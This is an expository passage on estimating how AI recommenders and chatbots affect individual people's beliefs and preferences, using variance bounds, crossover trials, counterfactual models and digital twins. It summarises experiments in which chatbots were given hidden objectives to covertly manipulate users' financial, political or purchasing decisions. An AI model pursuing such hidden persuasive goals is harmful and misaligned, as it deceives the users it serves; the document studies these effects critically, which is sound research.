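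A causal forest automatically searches for groups of people whom the AI affects differently. To build one tree, an algorithm splits the participants by one characteristic at a time, such as age or past viewing, and picks the split that makes the estimated effects on the two sides differ most. It continues until the groups are small, then estimates the effect in each group from participants whose data it did not use to choose the splits. The forest averages many such trees, each built from a different random sample, to estimate the effect for each person, perhaps 27.3 points for Ana.

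That number looks like an individual effect, but it is a conditional average effect, estimated from users whose recorded characteristics resemble Ana's. Write τ for a person's individual effect and τ(X) for the average effect among people with characteristics X. Then

Var(τ) = Var(τ(X)) + E[Var(τ | X)].

An experiment identifies the first term on the right, the variance between groups, but not the second, the variance among people within the same group. In the eight-user example, two groups of equal size with average effects of 25 and 5 points give a standard deviation of 10 points between groups. If those estimates were exact, the standard deviation of individual effects would be at least 10 points, but it could be far larger.

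### Comparing how widely outcomes vary

If a treatment changes everyone's score by the same amount, the spread of scores stays the same. A difference in spread too large to be due to chance therefore shows that effects vary. But effects can also vary when the spread stays the same, as they did with the earlier recommender that turned each score y into 90 − y.

The two spreads also limit how much individual effects can vary. Let σ1 and σ0 be the standard deviations of Y(1) and Y(0), and let ρ be the correlation between the two outcomes across people. By the usual formula for the variance of a difference,

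Var(Y(1) − Y(0)) = σ1² + σ0² − 2ρσ1σ0.

Randomization identifies σ1 and σ0, but not ρ. A correlation must lie between −1 and 1. If ρ is 1, the right side equals (σ1 − σ0)², and if ρ is −1, it equals (σ1 + σ0)². Taking square roots gives

|σ1 − σ0| ≤ standard deviation of individual effects ≤ σ1 + σ0.

These limits use only the standard deviations. When the two distributions have different shapes, ρ cannot reach both extremes, and the full distributions give tighter limits. For yes-or-no outcomes, comparing the standard deviations adds no information, because the share of people who answer yes already determines the standard deviation.

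### A chatbot with a hidden objective

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden objective, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. For 238 people, the interface flagged manipulative replies and explained the tactic behind them. The other 250 had an ordinary chat window. Everyone rated how true a related statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Beliefs moved towards the chatbot's objective by an average of 15.30 points (standard deviation 25.00) in the group with the ordinary chat window and 3.30 points (standard deviation 22.59) in the group that saw the flags.

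The treatment in this experiment is the disclosure, and its average effect is −12.0 points. Both groups talked to the same manipulative chatbot, so the data do not show how far the chatbot itself moved anyone. The 15.30 points may include some change that would have happened anyway, because the researchers offered participants the topics on which their belief and confidence were lowest, and people who give an unusually low rating tend to give a higher one the next time. This affects both groups alike, so it does not change the 12-point difference.

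The standard deviation of the disclosure's individual effects lies between about 2.4 points (25.00 − 22.59) and about 47.6 points (25.00 + 22.59). The table shows what different correlations would imply. The last column assumes that individual effects are normally distributed.

| Correlation between a person's shifts with and without disclosure | Standard deviation of individual effects | Share whom disclosure moved towards the chatbot's objective |
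|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | Almost none |
| 0.9 | 10.9 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 23.9 | 31% |
| 0 | 33.7 | 36% |
| −1 | 47.6 | 40% |

The disclosures protect nearly everyone by about 12 points in the first row but backfire for two people in five in the last. The two means and standard deviations are consistent with every row. A correlation of −1 is hard to believe, since it would mean that the people who best resist the chatbot on their own give in most after a warning. But even with a correlation of 0.9, which would be high for human attitudes, the disclosures make one person in seven worse off.

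The lower limit is less certain than it looks, because with groups of this size a gap of 2.4 points between the standard deviations is only about 1.6 standard errors, and chance could easily have produced it. The data are also consistent with the same effect of −12 points on everyone.

Measurement noise affects both limits, because people who rate the same statement twice seldom give the same number. If each rating contains random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the shift between two ratings contains error with a variance of 200. Subtracting this from each group's variance leaves standard deviations of 20.6 and 17.6, and limits of 3.0 and 38.2 points. Noise in the ratings may therefore account for much of the apparent possibility of extreme individual effects.

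Splitting the sample into subgroups would not narrow the range much in an experiment this small. The average effect has a standard error of 2.14 points, so the difference between two halves of the sample would have a standard error of about 4.3 points. Only a difference of more than 8 points would be distinguishable from chance.

Smith and colleagues also classified 1,927 messages from participants in the disclosure group. People who more often replied without resistance tended to move further towards the chatbot's objective (correlation 0.28). This correlation does not establish a conditional average effect for a susceptible group, because people wrote the messages during the treatment. As the researchers point out, people who were harder to persuade may have pushed back more.

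### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot instructed to argue quietly against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used the same chatbot without that instruction. The third also used the chatbot without that instruction, then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no policy question, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

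An average effect of 0.034 could easily result from shifts in opposite directions. If attitudes were about equally spread out in the covert and unmodified groups, the variance limits allow the standard deviation of individual effects to be anywhere from zero to twice the standard deviation of attitudes. The upper limit is nearly 60 times the average effect. The yes-or-no question detects backlash poorly because participants initially disagreed with the chatbot, so someone who reacted against its arguments would usually have kept giving the same answer with more conviction.

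Differences in exposure could also matter, since the chatbot argued only when the topic arose and some people may never have raised it. If the topic came up for one participant in ten and the chatbot had no effect on the rest, the average effect among those who discussed it would be 0.34 standard deviations, almost as large as the effect of the open conversation. Researchers can check this by comparing only the people in each group who raised the topic at least once. These people are comparable because the two chatbots behave identically until the topic first comes up.

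Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. The average effect supports this conclusion about the public as a whole, but a platform that wanted to know whether its chatbot had greatly changed a few heavy users would need to measure the effect among those users.

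*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports another experiment, in which advice from ChatGPT or a person had no average effect on how much people chose to give to charity. Researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. The average could stay the same even if good advice led one person to give more and another to give less. Researchers can see who changed their mind after receiving advice, because those participants stated a provisional decision first. But participants who received no advice gave only a final decision, so the experiment doesn't show how often people change their minds unprompted.

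### AI against expert persuaders

Even when an AI's average effect is large, some people may shift the opposite way. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. In the first two experiments, the AI raised agreement by an average of 13.9 points compared with the control group. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points in the first. If the AI's individual effects followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 14 points, about 16 percent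 of people would have moved away from the position it argued for.

The researchers split participants by 14 characteristics into 49 overlapping groups, and the AI was significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders in 45 of them. Its lead ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. After correction for the number of tests, only two characteristics were significantly associated with the size of the lead. The lead was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was fairly low (at the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those whose initial agreement was fairly high (at the 75th), perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to move. It was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points).

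These comparisons measure how much more persuasive the AI was than human persuaders. A group could be easily persuaded by both and show only a small difference between them. To learn whom an AI influences most, we would need to compare each group's response to the AI with its response to the non-political chat.

Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader. Some of the people who switched might have changed their answer after any conversation.

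Each human persuader held several conversations with different people, so Hackenburg and colleagues could estimate an average effect for each persuader. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average. Researchers cannot estimate an individual listener's response to one argument in the same way, because a person can hear it for the first time only once.

### Strengthened and flipped beliefs

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. In one condition, the researchers gave the AI a covert goal but did not tell it to manipulate. In another, they told it to use manipulative tactics. People in the comparison group read flip cards with arguments for the same side. The percentages below come from the counts in the paper. "Strengthened"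 refers to people who began neutral or in agreement with the goal, and "flipped" to people who began opposed.

| Topic and measure | Flip cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
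| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Across all three topics, the AI with a covert goal strengthened beliefs in 49 percent of the relevant participants, compared with 40 percent for the flip cards. On health alone, the AI was 8 percentage points behind the cards, a reversal that the pooled figures hide. The AI may just have been less convincing than the cards, which also argued for the goal, so this result is not evidence of backlash. Participants found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other topics. The health cards also looked like reviews from ordinary users, which people may have trusted more than the financial analysts' views on the finance cards.

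Neither measure can detect backlash in an individual. Someone who starts at 70 and drops to 30 after hearing the AI argue for a policy counts as "not strengthened", and so does someone who stays at 70. The measures also don't record the size of a change, so a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a move from 5 to 45 does not.

The paper reports that outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. But these tests pooled people who talked to an AI with people who read flip cards. They show that Indian participants changed their beliefs or took action at different rates, which could happen even if the AI's effect relative to the cards were the same in all three countries.

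### Opinions, choices and preferences

Most of these experiments measure opinions (what people say about a statement or policy), while others measure choices (what people pick on one occasion). A preference, in the sense relied on in the training objectives, lasts from one occasion to the next and determines how much a person values each option. An AI system can change one of these without changing the others.

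*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured opinions and actions in the same experiments. AI models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second, it also raised support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving people information about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions and the worst for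 gaining signatures.

Each data point in these correlations is a version of the AI, not a person, so we can't tell from them whether the people whom the conversation led to sign were the same people whose support rose. The correlations are also imprecise. With 15 points, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight points the range is wider.

The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and it increased signing mainly among those who did. The average change in opinion was small partly because it included supporters, who had little reason to change their minds. A researcher who measured only opinions would have concluded that the AI hardly affected supporters, and would have missed that it led more of them to sign.

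In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With a search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 percent of people chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot that actively promoted them, 61.2 percent did. The average effect is therefore 38.8 points, so the chatbot must have changed the choice of at least 38.8 percent of people.

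It is less clear whether the chatbot changed what participants wanted. They could swap their book for a dollar, and between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot created real interest in the books it promoted. But the averages would also be similar if some people valued the promoted book more than the one they would have found alone and others valued it less. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points among people a chatbot had persuaded and by 1.2 points among those who had used the search engine. Because the same people decided twice, the researchers could see who reversed their decision. None of these measures shows whether people would look for similar books a month later, which a lasting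 change in taste would involve.

Choices can change even when beliefs stay much the same. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) studied about 4,000 Americans and had some of them talk briefly with an AI about inflation. The AI mostly advised them to cut back on spending. The advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but their uncertainty and their understanding of economics stayed largely the same. A recommender system that infers tastes from purchases could misclassify such a change in spending as a change in preferences.

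Whether a shift lasts is a better guide to preferences than a rating taken minutes after a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 people rated the policies once more. The AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Everyone's shift may have faded to about a seventh of its original size, or one person in seven may have kept the whole shift while the rest returned to where they would have been otherwise. Both would produce the same average, but only the second would give a designer reason to worry about a permanent change in particular users. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but conversations designed to reinforce those beliefs had no detectable effect.

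### Experiments on real feeds

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Showing people more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party changed their feelings towards that party by an average of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers detected no difference in this effect between Republicans and Democrats. This average is small compared with how much people's feelings usually vary, so it is compatible with larger changes in both directions among individuals.

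*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect of switching feeds depended on which feed a user had before. The researchers randomly assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. One explanation is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed afterwards. However, users had chosen their original feeds themselves, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

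This affects the choice of baseline. Suppose Ana has used an algorithmic feed for years, and a platform measures the algorithm's influence on her by turning it off for seven weeks. The platform may find little effect because the influence persists after the algorithm is off. Both experiments measured political attitudes, not how a feed changes a person's taste for different kinds of content.

### Do people respond in parallel?

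The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that when people of different parties and backgrounds receive the same information, their views move in the same direction and by similar amounts. He bases this on a large collection of survey experiments, in which he found little sign of any group reacting against a message. If he is right, an average effect is a fair summary for most groups.

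Some of the evidence on AI fits this view. Only two of 14 characteristics significantly changed the AI's lead over human persuaders. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), one form of disclosure about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on all 60 policy issues tested. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the statistical method pulls each issue's estimate towards the overall average, and the researchers chose issues on which AI was already known to be persuasive. Experiments on voting also give little support to the idea that partisans reject opposing arguments. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that short chatbot conversations were particularly effective at softening the views of voters who supported the other candidate.

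That last result also shows that some groups change their opinions more than others. Initial opinion makes the most consistent difference in these experiments, as people who start out opposed or unconvinced change their opinions more. Part of this comes from the limits of the scale, although Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that such ceiling effects did not explain the pattern in the petition experiments.

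Coppock's claim is about group averages, which affect only the first term in the variance formula. If Republicans and Democrats both move by 5 points on average, party explains none of the variation in individual effects. Within each party, everyone could have moved by 5 points, or half could have moved by 25 and half by −15. Experiments that find no group with a negative average are good evidence against the idea that partisans typically react with backlash, but every group could still contain individuals who do.

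Other figures that researchers describe as heterogeneity measure differences between models or experiments rather than between people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 participants and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. It attributes about 76 percent of the variation between the estimates to real differences between the experiments and the rest to sampling error. Experiments could differ this much even if the AI in each one affected every participant equally.

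Even if people respond similarly to the same message, AI systems often send them different messages. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, told AI models to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The models substantially raised or lowered average belief, depending on their instructions. Arguing against the theory also produced more large changes in belief, so the two treatments differed in how their effects were distributed across people as well as in direction.

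In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people discussed an issue aloud with an AI and placed their opinion on a scale from −5 (something did not go far enough) to 5 (it went too far). Compared with a control group, an AI that took the "not far enough" position moved opinions by −0.96 points, and one that took the "too far" position moved them by 0.38. If a chatbot took the first position with half its users and the second with the other half, its average effect would be −0.29 points, even though it had pushed the two halves 1.34 points apart. A recommender that learns which videos hold each user's attention can also move users in opposite directions, without anyone instructing it to take a side.

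## Estimating what one person's preferences would have been

An AI system can affect different people in opposite ways, so an average effect is a poor guide to Ana's missing score, the interest in politics she would have had at the end of March on the baseline. Researchers can estimate that score by comparing Ana with herself at another time, or by building a model of her and simulating the three months on the baseline.

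### Comparing people with themselves

In a crossover trial, each participant gets both treatments in random order. A single-person trial switches one person back and forth between treatments several times. Doctors use such trials for long-term conditions like chronic pain, with drugs that wear off soon after the patient stops taking them.

Holland named two assumptions that let us use the same person at another time as the missing comparison. Temporal stability means that a person's response to a treatment does not depend on when it happens. Causal transience means that the effects of one treatment, and of measuring the response to it, are gone before the next treatment begins. An election campaign can violate temporal stability, and a lasting change of taste violates causal transience.

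Suppose Ana's interest in politics would stay at 20 if she never used the recommender. She alternates between months with the recommender, each of which adds 10 points, and months on the baseline. The table shows her score at the end of each month in three cases, which differ in how much of the added interest she loses during a baseline month.

| Month | All of it disappears | Half of it disappears | None of it disappears |
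|---|---|---|---|
| 1, recommender | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2, baseline | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| 3, recommender | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| 4, baseline | 20 | 27.5 | 40 |
| 5, recommender | 30 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 6, baseline | 20 | 28.8 | 50 |
| Average of recommender months minus average of baseline months | 10 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Interest added by the end of month 6 | 0 | 8.8 | 30 |

The comparison correctly gives 10 points when all the added interest disappears. It gives its lowest estimate, zero, when none of it disappears and the lasting effect is largest. In that case, the recommender has raised Ana's interest by 30 points, but the comparison misses the increase because each baseline month begins with everything the recommender has added so far.

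Statisticians call this problem carryover. It also makes the result depend on the order of the treatments. If none of the added interest disappeared and Ana started with a baseline month, her scores would be 20, 30, 30, 40, 40 and 50, and the comparison would give an effect of 10 points. A crossover trial with half its participants in each order would give an average effect of 5 points.

Comparing monthly changes instead of levels would help if the added interest lasts, since Ana then gains 10 points in every recommender month and none in the others. But if the interest disappears by the next month, she gains 10 points in one month and loses 10 in the next, so the difference between the two kinds of month is 20 points, twice the true effect. Researchers therefore need to know how quickly the interest fades before they choose a method, and they may not be able to work this out from Ana's scores.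 For example, an election campaign that added 10 points in months 1, 3 and 5 would produce the right-hand column even if the recommender had no effect.

The usual remedy is a washout period, a break long enough for the earlier treatment to wear off. If half of Ana's added interest disappears each month, a four-month break reduces 10 points to less than 1. Real effects may take longer to fade. In the experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the AI's average effect on opinions was still 1.9 points after five to ten months, down from 12.9. A longer break also makes it more likely that something else will change Ana's taste, and no break is long enough if the treatment's effect is permanent. In the experiment on X's feed, turning the algorithm on moved some political opinions but turning it off had no comparable effect, as would happen with carryover.

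Researchers who suspect carryover can discard the data collected after the first switch. The remaining data form an ordinary randomized experiment, which can estimate only the average effect across people.

Single-person trials work better for short-lived effects. Every morning for a year, a platform could randomly give Ana either the recommender's feed or the baseline feed, then compare her clicks on the two sets of days. This estimates the average effect of one day's feed on Ana's clicks that day. It works even if earlier days still affect her, because random assignment spreads their influence evenly over both sets. But it does not estimate the effect of three months on the recommender compared with three months on the baseline, because a random daily sequence will almost never contain three straight months of either.

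More frequent measurement shows when a person's view moved, but not what would have happened otherwise. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had a language model argue with people and asked them to rate their belief after each of its messages. They sorted the ratings of 84 people into two groups. In one group, 44 people moved by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40 moved by an average of 0.44, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back. The sorting method would have split any sample in two, so the groups may be the lower and upper halves of a continuous range. Moore and colleagues also warn that repeated questions can themselves change people's answers. Such changes would violate causal transience even if the persuasion had no lasting effect.

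### Revealed and replaced preferences

Comparing Ana in March with Ana in January also assumes that the same underlying preferences are there to be measured both times. Paul and Healy argue in *Transformative Treatments* that some treatments break this assumption. They imagine psychologists who randomly assign students to be bitten by a vampire or left alone. Beforehand, few students in either group want to be vampires. Afterwards, every bitten student reports a richer and more meaningful life and would not go back, while the others feel as they did before.

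According to Paul and Healy, the psychologists should conclude that the bite replaced the students' human preferences with vampire preferences, rather than that it satisfied a wish the students had not known they had. But we know this only because we know what vampire bites do. The experiment would produce the same data if the bite had revealed a hidden preference.

Their more realistic example is an introductory economics course that makes students more selfish. Random assignment rules out that selfish students chose the course, but it doesn't show whether the course gave students new preferences or helped them act on existing ones. Researchers could measure selfishness beforehand and estimate the effect separately for more and less selfish students, but that would only give an average for each group. To separate the two explanations, they would have to randomly assign some students to have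 existing preferences drawn out and others to have new ones created, and nobody knows how to do that.

Asking the students does not settle it either, because an indoctrinated student might sincerely report that the course had taught them to think clearly. The wording of the question can help a little. Moore and colleagues cite evidence that people give less biased answers when asked what they would otherwise have thought than when asked how much they changed, but the answer is still a guess about a situation the person never experienced.

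The same uncertainty applies to Ana. She might have enjoyed political videos all along if she had come across a good one, or the recommender may have given her a taste she would not otherwise have had. Her clicks could be identical in both cases. A penalty based on her January preferences would not distinguish between the cases either, so it could count against a recommender that helped her discover something she likes.

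Researchers might get some evidence by adding a treatment group that sees a varied sample of political videos, selected without regard to engagement. If these users' interest rose as much as Ana's, discovery would become more plausible. But the result would not be decisive, because repeated exposure can make people like things they had no prior taste for.

Paul and Healy's second conclusion, that a control group stops being a proper comparison once the treatment has turned the other group into different people, is too strong for average effects. Y(0) is the answer a student would have given without the bite, and the students who were not bitten still show what those answers would have been on average. The difference between the groups' average answers is therefore the bite's average effect on answers, even if the bite turned students into different people. The problem is interpreting the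 change as a gain for one person. If a student's satisfaction rises from 40 to 90, the two ratings may come from such different standards that the 50 points do not measure how much better off she is.

Most AI influence measured so far is far from "transformative" in Paul and Healy's sense. They reserve the word for changes to the core of someone's character, such as may follow from having a child, fighting in a war or converting to a religion. A reordered feed that shifts feelings towards a political party by an average of 2 points does not meet that definition, although it could still affect a few people deeply. A chatbot that somebody confides in daily for years could come closer. But even small changes raise the question of whether an AI system revealed a preference or created it.

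### Inferring where a user started

A model of the user makes it possible to estimate a missing trajectory without switching anyone back and forth. Carroll and colleagues proposed such an estimator in 2022 to supply the counterfactual preferences in their penalty on preference shifts. For Ana, the estimator starts again from January, because the recommender has already influenced her tastes by April. A forecast from April could only predict how those tastes would develop if the platform changed its policy then.

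The method uses two neural networks. The first estimates a probability distribution over a user's initial preferences from the user's later slates and choices. Researchers have no record of true preferences to train it on, so they use the choice model to turn the distribution into a predicted first choice, then adjust the network until its predictions match what users actually chose.

Bayes' rule then adds the evidence from the user's first choice, which was not part of the network's input. Suppose Ana's behaviour from February onwards suggests a 60 percent probability that she was already keen on politics in January, but the first video she picked was about cooking. If keen users would pick that video 30 percent of the time and other users 80 percent, the two possibilities get weights of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The probability that she started out keen falls to 0.18/(0.18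 + 0.32), or 36 percent.

The second network learns how preferences develop from a given starting point by reconstructing the histories of real users from their estimated initial preferences. To estimate what Ana would have wanted under random recommendations, the procedure draws a random slate, simulates her choice from it, adds both to an imaginary history and uses the network to predict her next preferences. It repeats these steps until the imaginary history reaches the end of March. Many such runs give a distribution of the preferences she might have had.

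The estimator depends on a correct or nearly correct choice model. Even then, different beliefs about a user's preferences can imply the same choices. Carroll and colleagues found that this ambiguity did little harm in their simulation, but they restricted the estimates to combinations of bell-shaped curves on a circle, and real preferences may not fit that form.

The records must also come from varied past policies, or the networks will have to predict how users respond to slates unlike any in the data. The test by Carroll and colleagues was favourable in this respect. They trained their models on simulated users with histories of ten steps each, and about 40 percent of the slates were exactly those that the random baseline would have shown. A company that had always used a strongly personalized recommender would have much less varied data.

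In the simulation, the estimates of initial preferences were about as accurate as exact inference with full knowledge of how preferences change. The counterfactual estimates were somewhat worse. Carroll and colleagues could check them by running the same simulated users under random recommendations, which no company can do with its customers. They say accuracy probably fell because the starting point was itself an estimate and the policy differed from those in the training data.

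The penalty experiments did not use the full procedure. Their random recommendations always offered the same even mix of content, whatever the user had picked before. This made it possible to train a network to output the distribution of counterfactual preferences directly, without simulating any choices.

### What a fresh simulation leaves out

The estimator uses everything Ana did between January and March, but only to work out where she started. In symbols, with π′ for the alternative policy and u_T for preferences at the end,

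P(u_T under π′ | Ana's record) ≈ Σ P(u_T under π′ | u_0) · P(u_0 | Ana's record),

where the sum runs over possible initial preferences u_0. After January, the simulation draws new random events.

Suppose that, on the baseline, half the people who start where Ana did would end March at 20, and the other half would end at 40 because something draws them into politics that spring. Ana was drawn in when her sister took a job with a party, so her baseline score would have been 40. The simulation weights 20 and 40 equally, so its average is 30. More runs make that average more precise but no closer to 40, because it is taken over people with the same inferred start, as in the interventional effects discussed earlier.

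A better model of how preferences change would not remove this limit. Carroll and colleagues also describe an ideal version in which researchers know the true rules of change and infer the user's whole internal state in January, including beliefs and anything else that affects later behaviour. That version also runs forward from January with new random events, so it would recover Ana's own trajectory only if her January state already determined everything that happened to her afterwards.

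### Inferring the person's own noise

Pearl's method for calculating counterfactuals keeps those events fixed. The first step, abduction, infers the background noise, ε, from what happened. The second, action, changes the treatment but leaves the noise alone. The third, prediction, calculates the outcome. The introductory post *What is a counterfactual?* uses a game of chance as an example. To work out how a different move would have turned out, we have to know whether the die would have landed the same way. Abduction keeps the original roll, whereas a new simulation would roll the die again.

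People who did not previously follow politics average 50 with the recommender and 25 on the baseline, and Ana scored 55. The table applies the three steps to her with three models. In each model, e and f are independent noise terms that vary from person to person and have the same distribution, which is symmetric around zero.

| How noise affects the two scores | Score with recommender | Score on baseline | Ana's estimated baseline score | Estimated effect on Ana |
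|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same way | 50 + e | 25 + e | 30 | 25 |
| Independently | 50 + e | 25 + f | 25 on average | 30 |
| In opposite ways | 50 + e | 25 − e | 20 | 35 |

Ana's e is 5 in all three models, but they differ in what that 5 means on the baseline. It might be a general liking for politics, luck that only users of the recommender could have had, or an openness to recommendations that would have kept her away from politics on the baseline. For each group, the three models predict the same distribution of scores, so they fit every randomized comparison of the recommender and baseline groups equally well.

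*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) proves this in general for simulators that have the same outcome distributions but connect a person's two outcomes differently. In its example, a treatment raises the average outcome from 5 to 6 in two simulators, but 87 percent of people benefit in one and 61 percent in the other.

The assumption can be hard to notice when a simulator deals with choices instead of scores. A standard way to simulate a choice is to give each option the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, and pick the option with the highest total. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) performs abduction by keeping these random numbers fixed when the treatment changes. A person then switches to another option only if that option has become more likely relative to the one they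 chose.

Experiments do not settle whether this is true, although it sounds reasonable. In the earlier example, 40 percent of users favour politics on the baseline and 50 percent with the recommender. With only two options, a Gumbel simulator implies that the recommender turns nobody away from politics, so 80 percent of those who favour politics with the recommender would have done so without it. A simulator that draws new random numbers for each condition gives 40 percent, and one in which the recommender turns away as many people as possible gives zero. The 2019 paper acknowledges that data alone cannot distinguish its mechanism from others that reproduce the same probabilities.

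Learning the model from more data does not help by itself. *Deep Counterfactual Estimation with Categorical Background Variables* (2022) explains that different structural functions, the rules that turn causes and noise into outcomes, can fit the same observations but give different counterfactuals. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) proves that counterfactuals are identified if we also assume that the noise is a single number and that the outcome always rises with it. Ana would then have the same rank among similar people in both conditions, so her baseline score would be the score at that rank in the baseline condition.

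A single number is unlikely to be enough to describe a person's tastes. Ana could score 55 because she takes easily to politics or because she is easily led by recommendations. The 2023 paper offers a way to measure how uncertain the counterfactuals are in cases that do not meet its conditions.

Better information about Ana makes the models' estimates differ less, because less is left to the noise. If the platform knew about her sister's job, and could tell from other users' records how much such events usually matter on the baseline, it could include the job in the models. The models would then differ only in how they treat whatever remained unexplained.

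### How well language models predict individuals

Several research groups have tried to replace purpose-built user models with "digital twins", language models that each play a particular person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the largest test, with 19 new studies and 164 outcomes. They gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, on topics including personality, abilities and economic preferences, then asked the twins and the people the same new questions.

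They measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between a twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. A twin that answered 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 would score 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers to the same question.

| Information given to the language model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
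|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Most of the accuracy comes from general patterns in how people answer. The correlation better measures how well the twin predicts differences between individuals, and at 0.20 it accounts for about 4 percent of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues describe two earlier studies that looked more promising, in which twins matched people's answers 85 and 88 percent as accurately as people matched their own answers when asked again. One of those studies calculated correlations across questions for each person, which raises a model's score for predicting that some questions get higher answers than others from nearly everyone.

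A person's past responses to closely related items seem to predict their preferences better than a broad profile does. Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, used data from 301 young adult smokers who had each rated ten quit-smoking messages on a five-point scale. Digital twins given a smoker's profile and seven of the ratings predicted the exact values of the other three at best 45 to 49 percent of the time. Language models without the rating history managed at most 39 percent. A recommender has thousands of past choices for each user, so it could predict clicks even better. Han and colleagues did not try to predict the messages' effects on smoking, which the ratings don't measure.

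*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict how far a conversation had changed someone's belief. In the study, 1,035 people talked to a chatbot about an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after. In some conditions the chatbot had a hidden goal. Four language models, including the one behind the chatbot, then predicted each person's second rating from the first rating and the conversation. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46.

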